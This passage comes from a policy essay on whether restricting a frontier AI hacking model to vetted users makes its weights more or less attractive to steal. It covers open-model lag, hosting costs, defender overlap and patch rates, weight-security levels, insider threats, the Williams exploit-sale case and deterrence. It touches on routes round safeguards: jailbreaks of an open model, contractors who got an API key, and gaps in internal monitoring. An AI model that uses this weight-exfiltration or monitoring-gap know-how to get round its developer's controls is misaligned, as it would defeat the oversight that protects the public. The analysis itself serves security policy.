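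The example also assumes that the extra value from restriction lasts for the whole lag, but with Mythos it didn't. The extra $1 million a month mostly represents ordinary abilities that nobody could buy, and Anthropic put those on sale with Fable 5 after two months, while a free model took about five. Stolen weights would then have been worth $12 million under restriction (5 × $2 million + 2 × $1 million), against $10 million under general sale, a rise of 20 per cent instead of 50. Restriction would then make theft less attractive if it brought the chance of success below about 4.2 per cent, so the 4 per cent thief in the table would have done slightly worse.

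Thieves also lose time preparing. If they need two months after a model's release to break in, copy the weights and set up the hardware, they get ten months of use when open-weight models lag by 12 months. When the lag is four months, they get only two months of use, so the preparation time halves the value of the theft.

### Who still needs the newest model

The lag and the monthly advantage both depend on the attacker's goal. For ordinary intrusion, both are already small, as Uren argued, and later tests mostly support him. K3 finished "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts, compared with six of ten for Mythos Preview. At that rate, seven independent attempts would give K3 about an even chance of at least one success. UK AISI / CAISI take K3's result to mean that it can attack small, weakly defended companies without help once someone has given it a way in. The simulated network has no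 defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so these results apply to companies where nobody is monitoring for intrusions.

Some criminals may even prefer the weaker free model to a stolen login for a better one. Saxe argues in *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency* that closed services deter attackers because the developer's logs would expose their methods and targets if they were discovered later. GLM-5.2 was the first widely adopted open model that could carry out long tasks without leaving the developer such a record. Stolen weights would offer the same privacy, unlike a stolen Mythos account.

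Open models can also build exploits for well-defended software if somebody else has already found the flaw. Browser makers often publish a fix in their source code before the update reaches users. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 worked backwards from such fixes in Firefox and produced working exploits for six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. The exploits required the victim to click once. They stop working on a computer as soon as it installs the update, but a criminal may accept that if a replacement costs only $1,000.

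K3 did less well on harder problems when Irregular tested it on three sets of them in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks*. It did well on short technical tasks. On a set of multi-stage attacks that no publicly evaluated model could solve at the end of 2025, it became the first open-weight model to record a success. On the third set, which asks for new flaws in real, widely used software, it made progress but solved nothing. Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to reliability over long operations than to basic knowledge.

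Epoch AI judged that Mythos Preview's clearest advance was in building exploits and that the evidence for a jump in finding flaws was weaker. A buyer who wants a list of possible flaws can use GLM-5.3, but one who wants a reliable way into an up-to-date phone still has a reason to want the newest closed model. The people who pay for that kind of access are mostly intelligence services and the brokers who supply them, a small group with by far the most money. A short average lag therefore removes most of the potential customers for a stolen model but does little to deter the richest ones.

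Real attacks provide little evidence so far. Blanco, citing Lambert, reports that nobody had publicly linked a serious attack to GLM-5.3 by 6 October, more than a month after its weights came out. But victims rarely know which model an attacker used, and a month is a short time. Researchers also found in August that attackers had used open-source AI agents in an automated attack on Taiwan's government, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). Still, if criminals have had something close to Mythos Preview for free and done little with it, something other than hacking ability may be holding them back, and a stolen copy of Mythos would be worth less to them than its test scores suggest.

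### What it costs to run a very large model

Weights are free to copy but expensive to use, because the chips that run a model have to hold every number in its weights in memory. Modern models use only some of these numbers, called parameters, for each word. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters and uses 104 billion at a time. Using fewer makes each answer faster and cheaper, but it doesn't reduce the memory the model needs.

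Lambert's Interconnects essay estimates that Mythos needs about 100 Nvidia H100 chips, based on a guess that the model has around 8 trillion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the model would fill the memory of 100 H100s, which hold 80 gigabytes each. The same arithmetic, with Lambert's price of about $100 per chip per day, gives rough figures for the free alternatives.

| Model | Parameters | H100 chips needed to hold it | Cost per day | Cost per month |
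|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 0.7 trillion | 9 | $900 | $27,000 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 35 | $3,500 | $105,000 |
| Mythos (Lambert's guess) | 8 trillion | 100 | $10,000 | $300,000 |

Real servers need some spare memory, while compressing the weights reduces the memory needed, so only the proportions are very useful. Lambert also warns against treating the size estimate as fact.

On these figures, a criminal gains from a stolen Mythos only if it brings in at least $9,100 a day (about $270,000 a month) more than GLM-5.3 would. Below that level, the stolen weights are worth nothing to the thief, even if no open model ever catches up. The cost hardly matters to a state that spends as much on cyber operations as North Korea does.

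Small users of open models can pay a hosting company by the token instead. AISI's price for a full network run with GLM-5.2, which is the same size as GLM-5.3, is $46, so $900 would buy about 20 runs. An attacker who needs fewer than about 20 runs a day saves money by using a host, but the host can keep logs.

### Whether wider sale shortens the lag

The calculations so far assume the same lag under both policies, but restriction may lengthen it by making distillation harder. Suppose restriction delays the open equivalent by two months. If the lag under general sale is four months, the stolen model is worth $8 million under general sale and $18 million under restriction (six months at $3 million). Because the stolen model is worth 2.25 times as much, restriction makes theft less attractive only if it cuts the chance of success from 5 per cent to below 2.2 per cent. With a 12-month lag, the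 ratio is 1.75 and the threshold is about 2.9 per cent. If restriction does slow copying, it therefore raises the value of a stolen model proportionally more when the lag is short, because two extra months add half to a four-month lag but only a sixth to a 12-month one.

The evidence that copying determines how quickly open-weight models gain hacking skill is mixed. The Decoder argued that K3's results fit the accusations of copying against Moonshot, since a developer copying models with safeguards would pick up their coding skill but not their hacking skill. If so, the protection was brief, because three months later K3.1 Pro could do most of Moonshot's exploitation test, even with the filter. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog* describes the model as K3 with substantially more computing power spent on the last stage of training.

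Z.ai gives a similar account of GLM-5.3. It has the same underlying model as GLM-5.2, and the company attributes the improvement to more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and a program scores the results. KrASIA reports that this doubled the model's exploit score. Exploits suit this kind of training because a computer can check whether one works. A company suspected of copying has a motive to credit its own training, and a closed model may have helped write the practice tasks. But Z.ai can't have copied much from Fable 5, which had been on sale for less than seven weeks in total when GLM-5.3 came out, though it had more time to copy from other American models.

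The White House held in April that a copied model never reaches the original's full performance. Lebovic (2026), in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled*, replied that this was no longer reliably true, citing GLM-5.1's hacking results. So copying probably helps Chinese developers build a good general coding model quickly, and they can then train the hacking skill themselves. In that case, even withholding the whole model may not delay them much, since GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview in about five months.

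Chinese developers could also choose to lengthen the lag. Baptista and Chen report that Z.ai first gave GLM-5.3 to selected partners, much as Anthropic did with Mythos, and held back the weights for safety work. Gabriel Wagner of the Beijing consultancy Concordia AI said he knew of no earlier case of a Chinese lab publicly giving safety as a reason for such a delay. After publication, Fasano and colleagues still got past the model's safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time with simple techniques. One company's delay also lengthens the lag only until another publishes an equally good model. For a thief who already held stolen weights worth $2 million a month, the two-week delay Z.ai planned would have been worth about $1 million.

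## Whether giving defenders the model first makes a stolen copy worth less

A stolen model loses its advantage once a free equivalent exists, but defenders might reduce that advantage sooner. If vetted users run the model on widely used software and fix the flaws it finds, a thief who later runs a stolen copy on the same software will find fewer flaws left to exploit. This is the best reason to think that restricting access lowers V, the value of the stolen model.

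Giving defenders the model first makes a stolen copy worth much less only if defenders have already found most of the flaws the thief's copy would find, and the fixes have reached the machines the thief wants to attack. Suppose defenders have found a share r of those flaws, and fixes have closed a share f of the ones they found on the target's machines. The thief can still use a share 1 − r × f of the flaws, so the head start achieves little if either r or f is small.

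### How often two searches find the same flaw

The rediscovery rate is the share of secret flaws that someone else finds independently within a given time. Ablon and Bogart estimated it in a 2017 RAND report, *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights*, using a private collection of more than 200 zero-days. On average, 6.9 years passed between a flaw's private discovery and public disclosure. Outsiders found about 5.7 per cent of the flaws within a year and less than 1 per cent within the first 90 days.

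People disputed those figures at the time. In Motherboard's *Zero Day Exploits Rarely Discovered By More Than One Group, Study Finds*, Brown, of the zero-day seller Exodus, put the average shelf life closer to one year. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* pointed out that the collection was small and perhaps unusual. RAND also measured how often flaws became public, not how often a hostile state finds one and keeps quiet. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found a higher overall rediscovery rate of 12.7 per cent, ranging from 10.8 per cent for Chrome to 21.9 per cent for Android. More than 60 per cent of the rediscoveries in those two products came within a month of the first disclosure.

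At rates like these, a head start would help defenders very little. An open-weight model took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. At 5.7 per cent a year, defenders with a five-month head start would have found about 2.4 per cent of the flaws a thief would find. Even at the Android rate, they would have missed almost four in five.

But those rates are for people with different tools and different hunches about where to look. A defender and a thief who use the same model would probably find more of the same flaws.

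Early in 2026, Linux kernel developers began receiving more duplicate bug reports. Willison (2026) quotes Willy Tarreau, who helps handle the kernel's security reports. Two years earlier, the team got two or three reports a week. By April it was getting five to ten a day, most of them correct, with daily cases of two people reporting the same bug, which Tarreau said had never happened before. In May Linus Torvalds, who leads Linux development, complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools". New kernel documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, states that several researchers often find the same bug with AI on the same day. Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports* reports that the kernel's rules now require people to report AI-found bugs in public. This is good evidence that overlap has risen, but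 we can't calculate a rate because nobody has published how many bugs only one person reported.

In a controlled test, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026), in *PROBE*, had AI models search 20 software projects for bugs of all kinds and repeated the search with two of the models. A second run reported 57 per cent of the first run's findings for one model and 63 per cent for the other. Runs of the first model overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the bugs that human maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. Most of these were ordinary bugs, not security flaws.

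*HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheap models could find 95 security flaws that an AI system built by Aisle, the start-up whose experiment R Street cites, had already discovered. The researchers, who work for Aisle, told the models which files to read but not what was wrong with them. The best model found 65 of the 95 flaws in four attempts. On average, a single attempt found 68 per cent of the flaws that the same model found in four.

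The overlap was much lower in some kinds of software. Every model found 21 of the flaws, 18 of them in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP. All the models missed 11 others, nine of them in C, the language of most operating systems and much server software. The flaws that defenders and thieves find may therefore overlap least in the software that is most valuable to break into.

*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (Tal, Kloos and colleagues, 2026) ran Claude models five times each on small demonstration programs. Of the flaws the models found that Snyk's own scanning tool also reports, 85 per cent appeared in all five runs. Half of the models' other 161 reports appeared in only one run. Some of the 161 were false alarms, but at least one was probably a real flaw that Snyk's tool had missed.

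Together, these tests suggest that nearly every run of a model finds the same core set of flaws, while a very long list of others turns up only rarely. Defenders who scan thoroughly will remove the core set. A patient thief can keep scanning until rarer flaws turn up, although each one takes more runs to find.

Anthropic's records contain another sign of this overlap. Patrick Garrity, who tracks Glasswing for the security firm VulnCheck, noticed that findings marked as duplicates in Anthropic's public ledger rose from two in September to 1,670 in November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a finding that turned out to be the same bug as another of its own, so more than a fifth of the ledger's 7,349 entries were cases of Anthropic's models finding the same bug twice. That definition does not support the reading in VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms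 Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), which treats the rise as a sign that outsiders were finding the flaws first.

Outsiders also find some of the same flaws. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, counted 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. According to Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Aisle also found and fixed a flaw in the encryption software OpenSSL well before Anthropic reported it.

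Weaker models may not protect defenders as well as Mythos does. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three of them on files where Mythos had found flaws. GPT-5.5 rediscovered two of the six flaws, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws is a small sample, and a better harness or a bigger budget might have helped. Still, the result suggests that defenders need Mythos, or something close to it, to make a stolen copy less useful.

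### Finding has outrun fixing

Anthropic scans open-source software itself and publishes a running count. The May figures come from VulnCheck and Coopersmith's *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure dashboard* (2026), and the November figures come from Anthropic (2026).

| | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Possible flaws found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Flaws reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
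| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 |
| Reported flaws since patched | 97 | 629 |

Over those 164 days, Anthropic's models found about 91 possible flaws a day, Anthropic sent out 21 reports a day, and maintainers patched about three flaws a day. At that pace, maintainers would need nearly four years to patch the 4,458 reported flaws that remain, even if no new reports arrived. The dashboard showed 421 patches around the time that GLM-5.3, a free model comparable to Mythos Preview, became available to everyone.

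VulnCheck counted only 217 findings marked as fixed, with 4,866 more reported to maintainers, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains why this is lower than Anthropic's 629. The higher count includes every reported flaw for which a fix has since come out, but only 217 of those are marked as fixed in the ledger. VulnCheck sells data on software flaws and Anthropic sells the model, so each has a reason to prefer its own number. Depending on which count is used, 4 or 12 per cent of reported flaws had a patch.

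Some of the backlog isn't dangerous. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports without an outside check, some at the maintainers' request. The developers of curl, a data-transfer program that many other programs use, decided that 19 of 34 published reports were not security flaws and rated six as low severity. Garrity found that, among flaws rated by both Claude and a maintainer, Claude rated 91.5 per cent critical or high, while the maintainers rated 51.3 per cent that way. A thief would have to sort through the same false alarms from a stolen copy, so the size of the backlog overstates how many dangerous flaws either side has.

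Companies that fix their own software have done much better than volunteers. In the spring, Anthropic reported that a Palo Alto Networks release contained more than five times as many patches as usual, and that Oracle was fixing flaws several times faster than it used to. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026) covers Anthropic's clean-up of its own systems. The best public case is Mozilla. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 Firefox flaws in two weeks early in the year. Mozilla rated 14 of them high severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws it fixed in 2025. Firefox 150 then shipped with the 271 fixes from Mythos Preview.

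The dashboard leaves out what partners fix in their own products, as Cornelißen notes, so the open-source figures make Glasswing look worse than it is. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) reports that the programme had verified at least 129,000 flaws by October. It is much harder to know how many of those flaws the partners have fixed.

A fix also protects only the machines that install it, and Anthropic warns that a patch on its dashboard may not be widely installed. Firefox usually updates itself within days, but many routers, cameras and factory controllers rarely get updates. G5 Cyber Security's *Zero-Day Facts of Life Revealed in RAND Study* reports that some manufacturers never pass a fix on to their customers. A published fix can even help attackers target machines that don't have it, as it helped GLM-5.3 build its Firefox exploits.

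Other software gets no scan. A hospital's booking system or a bank's in-house payment program may have thousands of flaws that no vetted user has looked for, and a stolen copy would be as useful for attacking them as it was the day Anthropic trained it. Anthropic has begun to close this gap. The Next Web's *Anthropic will give defenders what its strongest model finds* (2026) reports that business customers have been able to get their code scanned by Mythos 5 since August, though they receive only the findings. Anthropic also committed $35 million in credits to open-source security work.

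### What the thief has left

The table shows how much of a stolen copy's output would still work, using 1 − r × f. The first two overlaps are the human rates from RAND and Android. The 60 per cent overlap is roughly the share of findings that a second run of the same model repeats, and the 85 per cent overlap is the Snyk result for well-understood flaws. The 12 per cent repair rate is the share of Anthropic's open-source reports that have been patched, and the higher repair rates are invented.

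| Share of the thief's finds that defenders already have | 12% fixed | 50% fixed | 90% fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% | 99% left | 97% left | 95% left |
| 22% | 97% left | 89% left | 80% left |
| 60% | 93% left | 70% left | 46% left |
| 85% | 90% left | 58% left | 24% left |

Repair is currently the weaker of the two conditions. With 12 per cent fixed, raising the overlap from 6 to 85 per cent removes less than a tenth of the thief's finds. With the overlap at 60 per cent, raising the fixed share from 12 to 90 per cent removes about half.

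In the earlier invented example, restriction raised the value of stolen weights from $12 million to $18 million. If all of that value came from finding flaws, defenders would have to make a third of the thief's finds useless to cancel the increase. If defenders find 60 per cent of the flaws the thief finds, they would have to fix about 56 per cent of the flaws they find. If they fixed only 12 per cent, the open-source rate, the stolen copy would still be worth $16.7 million. Firefox may well be past 56 per cent, but most open-source projects are far below it. Fixing flaws doesn't reduce the part of V that comes from ordinary coding ability.

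The average also hides a difference between targets. An attacker needs only one way into an ordinary company. Suppose the stolen copy would find five usable flaws there, and each has a 54 per cent chance of having been fixed (60 per cent overlap × 90 per cent fixed). If the five are independent, the chance that at least one still works is about 95 per cent. Attacking an up-to-date phone or browser usually takes several flaws that work together. The chance that a particular chain of three still works is only 0.46 × 0.46 × 0.46, or about 10 per cent, though the thief may find a replacement for a fixed flaw. So a head start for defenders is most effective against the exploit chains that brokers pay the most for, and may make little difference to a ransomware gang.

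Restriction gives defenders a head start compared with open release, which would give attackers the model on the same day as everyone else. The comparison with general sale is less clear, because defenders with Mythos 5 keep their advantage over Fable 5 customers as long as the safeguards hold. Only the two months when Anthropic withheld the whole model can count as a head start that general sale would not have provided.

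### A list worth stealing

Finding flaws faster than maintainers can fix them also creates a list of unpatched flaws that could be stolen. By November outside security firms had confirmed 6,009 of Anthropic's findings as real, but Anthropic had passed only 1,862 findings to maintainers by that route. Some of the difference will be duplicates, but Anthropic and its contractors may have known of several thousand real flaws that maintainers did not. Anthropic says it lacks the capacity to report many confirmed bugs. Maintainers had another 4,458 flaws that were still unpatched.

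A thief who copied such a list wouldn't need the weights or the chips to run them, and wouldn't have to separate real flaws from false alarms. Pesoli and colleagues calculated that Mythos Preview's searches cost $420 to $830 per flaw. At that rate, finding the 4,458 flaws again would cost $1.9 million to $3.7 million, not counting the cost of checking them. Exploit prices would greatly overstate the list's value because most of the flaws would never become working exploits, but a spy agency might need only a handful.

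SecurityPal (2026) argues that Anthropic has in effect conceded the danger by publishing only a cryptographic hash of each undisclosed flaw. The hashes protect the public ledger, but not the copies held elsewhere. Six security firms have had part of the list, 680 projects have received reports, about 200 Glasswing organisations hold findings of their own, and business customers have had them too since August. The weakest of these probably has far worse security than Anthropic. Thieves might need to break into only one, because a large partner's bug tracker could contain enough flaws.

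The overlap that helps defenders also makes the list of unfixed flaws and the model's weights partly interchangeable to a thief. Someone who steals the weights can find many of the listed flaws again, and someone who steals the list gets much of what the model would find first. Restricting access keeps the list valuable for longer because outsiders are less likely to find the same flaws.

Publishing flaws sooner would leave fewer secret ones to steal. Anthropic generally gives maintainers 90 days before it publishes a flaw, and it plans to cut that to 30 days for high- and critical-severity flaws in January 2027, according to EconoTimes. Shorter deadlines may push maintainers to fix the serious flaws first. If they can't keep up, Anthropic will publish details before the flaws are fixed, and attackers will be able to read what they would otherwise have had to steal.

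## Enforcement: security, detection and punishment

Enforcement affects most of the terms in the formula for a thief's expected gain, p × V − C − q × F. Security lowers p, the chance that an attempt succeeds, and usually raises C, the cost of the attempt. Detection raises q, the chance of punishment. Courts and governments determine F, the severity of the punishment. Large enough changes in these terms might deter a thief even if V, the model's value to the thief, rises.

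### How well developers guard their weights

RAND (2024) is the standard reference on protecting model weights, but it is now more than two years old. It draws on interviews with 32 experts, many of them from AI companies and national security agencies, and lists 38 ways to steal weights, from guessing passwords to bribing staff to an armed break-in. The experts rated how feasible each method was for five classes of attacker, and the report describes five levels of security, one for each class.

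| Level | Whom it should stop | Some of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Hobbyists and untargeted attacks | Access controls and logins that need more than a password |
| 2 | Professional hackers making a moderate effort | All copies of the weights on a few monitored systems |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Fewer people with access, and software that lets them use the weights without easily copying them |
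| 4 | Most operations by leading intelligence agencies | Isolated storage and hardware that limits how fast data can leave |

Level 5 is for the top-priority operations of the most capable states.

Limiting how fast data can leave a developer's systems works against theft because model weights are very large. If Lambert's guess of 8 trillion parameters for Mythos is right, the weights fill about 8 terabytes at one byte each. Under a hypothetical limit of one gigabyte an hour, a thief would need 8,000 hours, or 11 months, to copy them. The open model GLM-5.3 took about five months to match Mythos Preview at building exploits. Compressing the weights would speed up the theft, but the developer only has to make copying take longer than open models take to catch up.

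Restricting access could make theft easier to detect. A limit of one gigabyte an hour on outgoing data allows roughly 250 million tokens of answers, which might be enough for a few hundred vetted organisations. A model on general sale has to send out far more, so its limit must be higher and a thief's copying is easier to hide.

On 4 December 2026 the Financial Times reported that security reviews put two leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, at or below level 3 (Mehta, 2026, *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*). Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official, told the newspaper that this was "well below what you need" against a state like China. Anthropic objected that RAND had made the assessments without access to its internal systems (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers,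 Security Reviews Warn*).

That may be a fair complaint about the exact level, but Anthropic's own August risk report supports the general conclusion. Its protections covered criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies. They did not cover sophisticated insiders or states with new zero-days, and Anthropic said no frontier developer could yet stop them.

According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic expects the incentive to steal weights to rise as it closes the other routes to a model's abilities. Stricter customer checks and defences against distillation make it harder to use Claude without safeguards, so stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. But Anthropic can apply both measures to a model on general sale too. The incentive therefore depends on how tightly a developer controls access, and restricting a model to vetted users is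 only the strictest form of control.

Anthropic lists ten controls on its weights, including limits on outgoing data, approval by two people before anyone can access the weights, and hourly logins for the most powerful accounts. It redacted caveats on six of the ten, so outsiders can't tell how well they work. thezvi (2026), in *Anthropic Risk Report*, complains that weight security has stayed at the same standard while the models improve. Anthropic plans "moonshot" research projects on stopping the best-resourced attackers. It also wants to log all critical AI development work and have AI search the logs for suspicious behaviour by staff.

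### Guarding against staff

Most of RAND's experts agreed that insiders were a significant risk, and developers have since hired people to watch for them. *The hottest job in AI right now may be counterintelligence* (Ma, 2026) reports that Anthropic had hired 33 people for counterintelligence work in 2026 by mid-November, up from 14 in 2025 and nine in 2024. *年薪百万，硅谷大厂急招反内鬼专家* (Huxiu, 2026), using data from the recruitment-data company Revelio Labs, reports that the number at OpenAI rose from nine to 22 in a year. Most of these jobs pay $200,000 to $500,000, and a former Secret Service agent said the two companies still couldn't find enough people.

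OpenAI has hired from the CIA and put parts of its offices behind turnstiles, while Meta keeps its Superintelligence Lab in a building that other staff can't enter (Constantin 2026, *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, summarising Financial Times reporting on both). Before its shares went on sale in November, Anthropic told investors that it had been "targeted by individuals seeking employment under false identities". It also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could pressure its employees.

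In October, someone found a recording device wrapped in tissue behind the television in a meeting room used by OpenAI's executives, according to Huxiu. *OpenAI bugging case highlights AI’s insider threat problem* (DiMolfetta and Croxton, 2026) reports that researchers called for tighter controls on what employees can access. Also in October, the FBI arrested a Saudi national who worked at OpenAI. Prosecutors had not charged him with foreign espionage, and the government had not said whether he was acting for anyone else, according to a Washington Post report quoted in Slashdot's *Saudi OpenAI Employee's Arrest Revives Fears US Tech Companies Are Hiring Spies* (2026).

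None of this is good evidence that restriction attracts more spies. Anthropic's counterintelligence hiring was already growing in 2025, before it restricted any model, and a company with valuable secrets would want counterintelligence staff under any release policy.

Better security also slows a developer down. Rosen told the Financial Times that it would mean cutting systems off from outside networks and giving staff less access to sensitive information. The slowdown hurts the developer, but much of the harm from stolen weights would fall on other people, so the developer will probably do less to protect the weights than the public would want. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, thinks the government should require developers to do more.

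### Whether restriction makes a model easier to guard

Anthropic says protecting weights will get harder, partly because the number of data centres is growing and the providers that run them have uneven security. Restricting access can keep that number down only while the developer withholds the whole model, as Anthropic did between April and June.

Partners can be a weak point, particularly if they hold the weights. RAND noted that at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had already leaked. These were Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in 2024. In both cases the developer had given copies to approved outsiders, and the weights then appeared online without anyone hacking the developer. Anthropic's partners use Mythos on servers that Anthropic controls, so a careless partner can lose a login or a list of software flaws but not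 the model.

The people who gained access to Mythos Preview in April were not partners. Anthropic's risk report describes what is apparently the same break-in. A few contractors at data-labelling companies, whose workers rate and correct a model's answers during training, used a flaw in a data-collection platform to get an API key. Roughly 50,000 people had access to Anthropic's models through such vendors, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026). The vendors, not Anthropic, vetted these people, and Anthropic now thinks someone with bad intentions could probably have been hired by a vendor.

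Developers hire this kind of contractor whether they restrict a model or sell it to everyone, so the known break-in is poor evidence that restriction created a new weak point. It is better evidence that limiting a model to a few customers does little to protect it if many more suppliers can also reach it.

A short list should still make misuse easier to trace, but in April Anthropic found out only through an outside tip. It then shut the contractors out within 90 minutes. Their traffic had gone through the vendors' platform instead of the usual customer service, so customer monitoring may not have covered it.

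Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff also has gaps. The LessWrong commenter asked whether the company would notice an employee who found a valuable zero-day in a model's output and sold it. It probably would not notice at the time. Its monitors check all of some kinds of internal use but only 0.2 per cent of others, and researchers read about 50 suspicious sessions a week. This monitoring is mostly meant to catch misbehaving models, not dishonest employees. But Anthropic logs most internal use, which would help investigators afterwards. Logs read only after something goes wrong do little to lower a thief's chance of success, but they raise the chance of punishment.

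### The Williams case

The nearest precedent for stealing a restricted AI hacking tool is the theft of restricted exploits by Peter Williams, an Australian general manager at an American defence contractor. The contractor was probably Trenchant, part of the arms company L3Harris, according to SecurityWeek's *US Sanctions Russian Exploit Broker Operation Zero*. Like a developer restricting access to an AI model, the contractor meant to sell the tools only to the US government and select allies, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*.

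Over three years Williams stole eight exploit components and sold them to Operation Zero, the Russian broker that advertised up to $20 million for a way into a phone. He signed contracts, took payment in cryptocurrency and agreed to provide technical support for further payments. He spent the money on holidays, watches, jewellery and property.

Williams pleaded guilty to two counts of theft of trade secrets on 29 October 2025. On 24 February 2026 a federal judge sentenced him to 87 months in prison and three years of supervised release, according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*. He also had to forfeit $1.3 million, cryptocurrency, a house and luxury goods. The US attorney in Washington put the sale price at up to $4 million. The gap between that figure and the $1.3 million may reflect support payments that he never received.

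If he received $1.3 million, he earned about $15,000 for each month of his sentence, and then lost the money. His employer lost $35 million, about 27 times what he received. Selling a restricted model's findings would be much the same crime, and prosecutors could also charge a thief who copied the weights with stealing trade secrets.

On the day of the sentence, the US government imposed sanctions on Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk and several associated people and companies. Baker McKenzie's *US sanctions Russian zero day exploit broker for theft of trade secrets* (2026) describes this as the first use of the Protecting American Intellectual Property Act. The sanctions freeze any property the targets have in the United States and bar Americans from doing business with them. According to the Treasury Department's *Treasury Sanctions Exploit Broker Network* (2026), the broker had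 already resold the stolen tools to at least one unauthorised user.

Sanctions can't undo that sale or put Zelenyuk in an American prison. They probably matter more to the next person in Williams's position, who would now break sanctions law as well as trade-secret law by selling to the same broker. They may also make sellers doubt that Operation Zero will pay, since banks and intermediaries outside Russia have a reason to avoid the broker.

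### What deters thieves

In the formula, doubling a thief's sentence has the same effect as doubling the chance of punishment, but people don't seem to behave that way. In a 2013 review of the research, the criminologist Daniel Nagin concluded that the chance of getting caught deters people more than the severity of the punishment. He found little evidence that making already long sentences longer deters much crime. Becker's reading of older American statistics suggested the same.

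Most of this research concerns ordinary crime, but there are reasons to expect a similar pattern among insiders. An engineer caught stealing by their employer loses their career before any trial, while an extra five years at the end of a long sentence may seem remote. Logging each vetted user's activity should therefore deter insiders more than a new law that doubles the maximum sentence, but only if they know about the logging. Secret logging may still help catch thieves.

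Restriction therefore affects the part of the punishment that people respond to most, at least for logins and for findings that vetted users handle. It does much less to deter anonymous hackers who break in from abroad.

Publicity about convictions may not help much either. *Booting the Booters* (Collier, Thomas and colleagues, 2019) studied police action against booters, services that take websites offline for a fee by flooding them with traffic. Well-publicised court cases had no consistent effect on the number of attacks, and taking down a single service reduced attacks only briefly. But a coordinated FBI operation in December 2018, which combined takedowns with arrests, cut attacks by about a third for at least ten weeks.

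Other criminal services have come back after larger operations. In January 2021 police from several countries seized the servers behind Emotet, a network of infected computers that criminals used to spread other malicious software. It was running again by November.

The grey market in AI accounts recovers even faster. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* describes a single reseller network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once. When Anthropic banned one account, another took its place. Accounts for a restricted model should be harder to replace, because each one needs a vetted person or organisation behind it.

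Banning an account can also come too late. The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons* describes a subscriber who used Claude to build a system that monitored about 25 million SIM cards in Mali. Anthropic thinks the subscriber was a consultant working with the state intelligence service. The finished system ran on other models on local machines, so banning the account had no effect on it. Similarly, someone who used a stolen login to find flaws would still know about them after the account was banned.

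A temporary disruption may still be more effective against stolen models than against drugs, because a stolen model loses value over time, while cocaine is as valuable after a ten-week interruption as before. If a free equivalent arrives five months after the theft, shutting down the thief's service for ten weeks removes nearly half of the model's useful life.

### Thieves beyond the reach of the law

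A state's hackers face almost no risk of punishment at home, because their government ordered the theft. An American indictment might stop them from travelling to countries that would arrest them, which is a minor penalty for someone on a state salary. The chance that anyone identifies them is also low. RAND reports that most advanced hacking groups operate for years before anyone discovers them, and several national security experts told its researchers that the public never hears of the vast majority of elaborate state attacks.

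States also pay less for each attempt than outsiders might assume. RAND warns against estimating a system's security from the price of breaking into it. If a Chrome exploit costs $500,000, a criminal must pay $500,000, but an intelligence service that already has one can reuse it. For such a service, C is the extra cost of one more operation, well below the cost of building the capability from nothing.

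Criminals whom a state tolerates fall in between. They pay for their own tools and can lose their servers or money, but they avoid prison as long as they stay in their home country and don't target their protectors. Operation Zero sells to the Russian government, which therefore has a reason to tolerate it.

American law has more influence over a Chinese company than over a spy agency, because the company may want American customers, investors or cloud services. In November the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of the apparent progress of Chinese AI developers came from abilities extracted from American models, and recommended that the government "impose costs on illicit extraction". The committee also found that businesses across the American economy already use Chinese open-weight models. Penalties could take away some of that business, which would both punish the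 company and make a distilled copy less valuable.

But the committee found that much of this use is hard to track, and anyone who has already downloaded a model can keep using it. The government would also have to show which answers a company trained on, and companies that buy data from resellers can claim not to know where it came from.

If penalties for distillation led Chinese developers to publish models later or to stop publishing the best ones, open models would lag further behind closed ones, which could make stolen weights more valuable.

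### One model and three thieves

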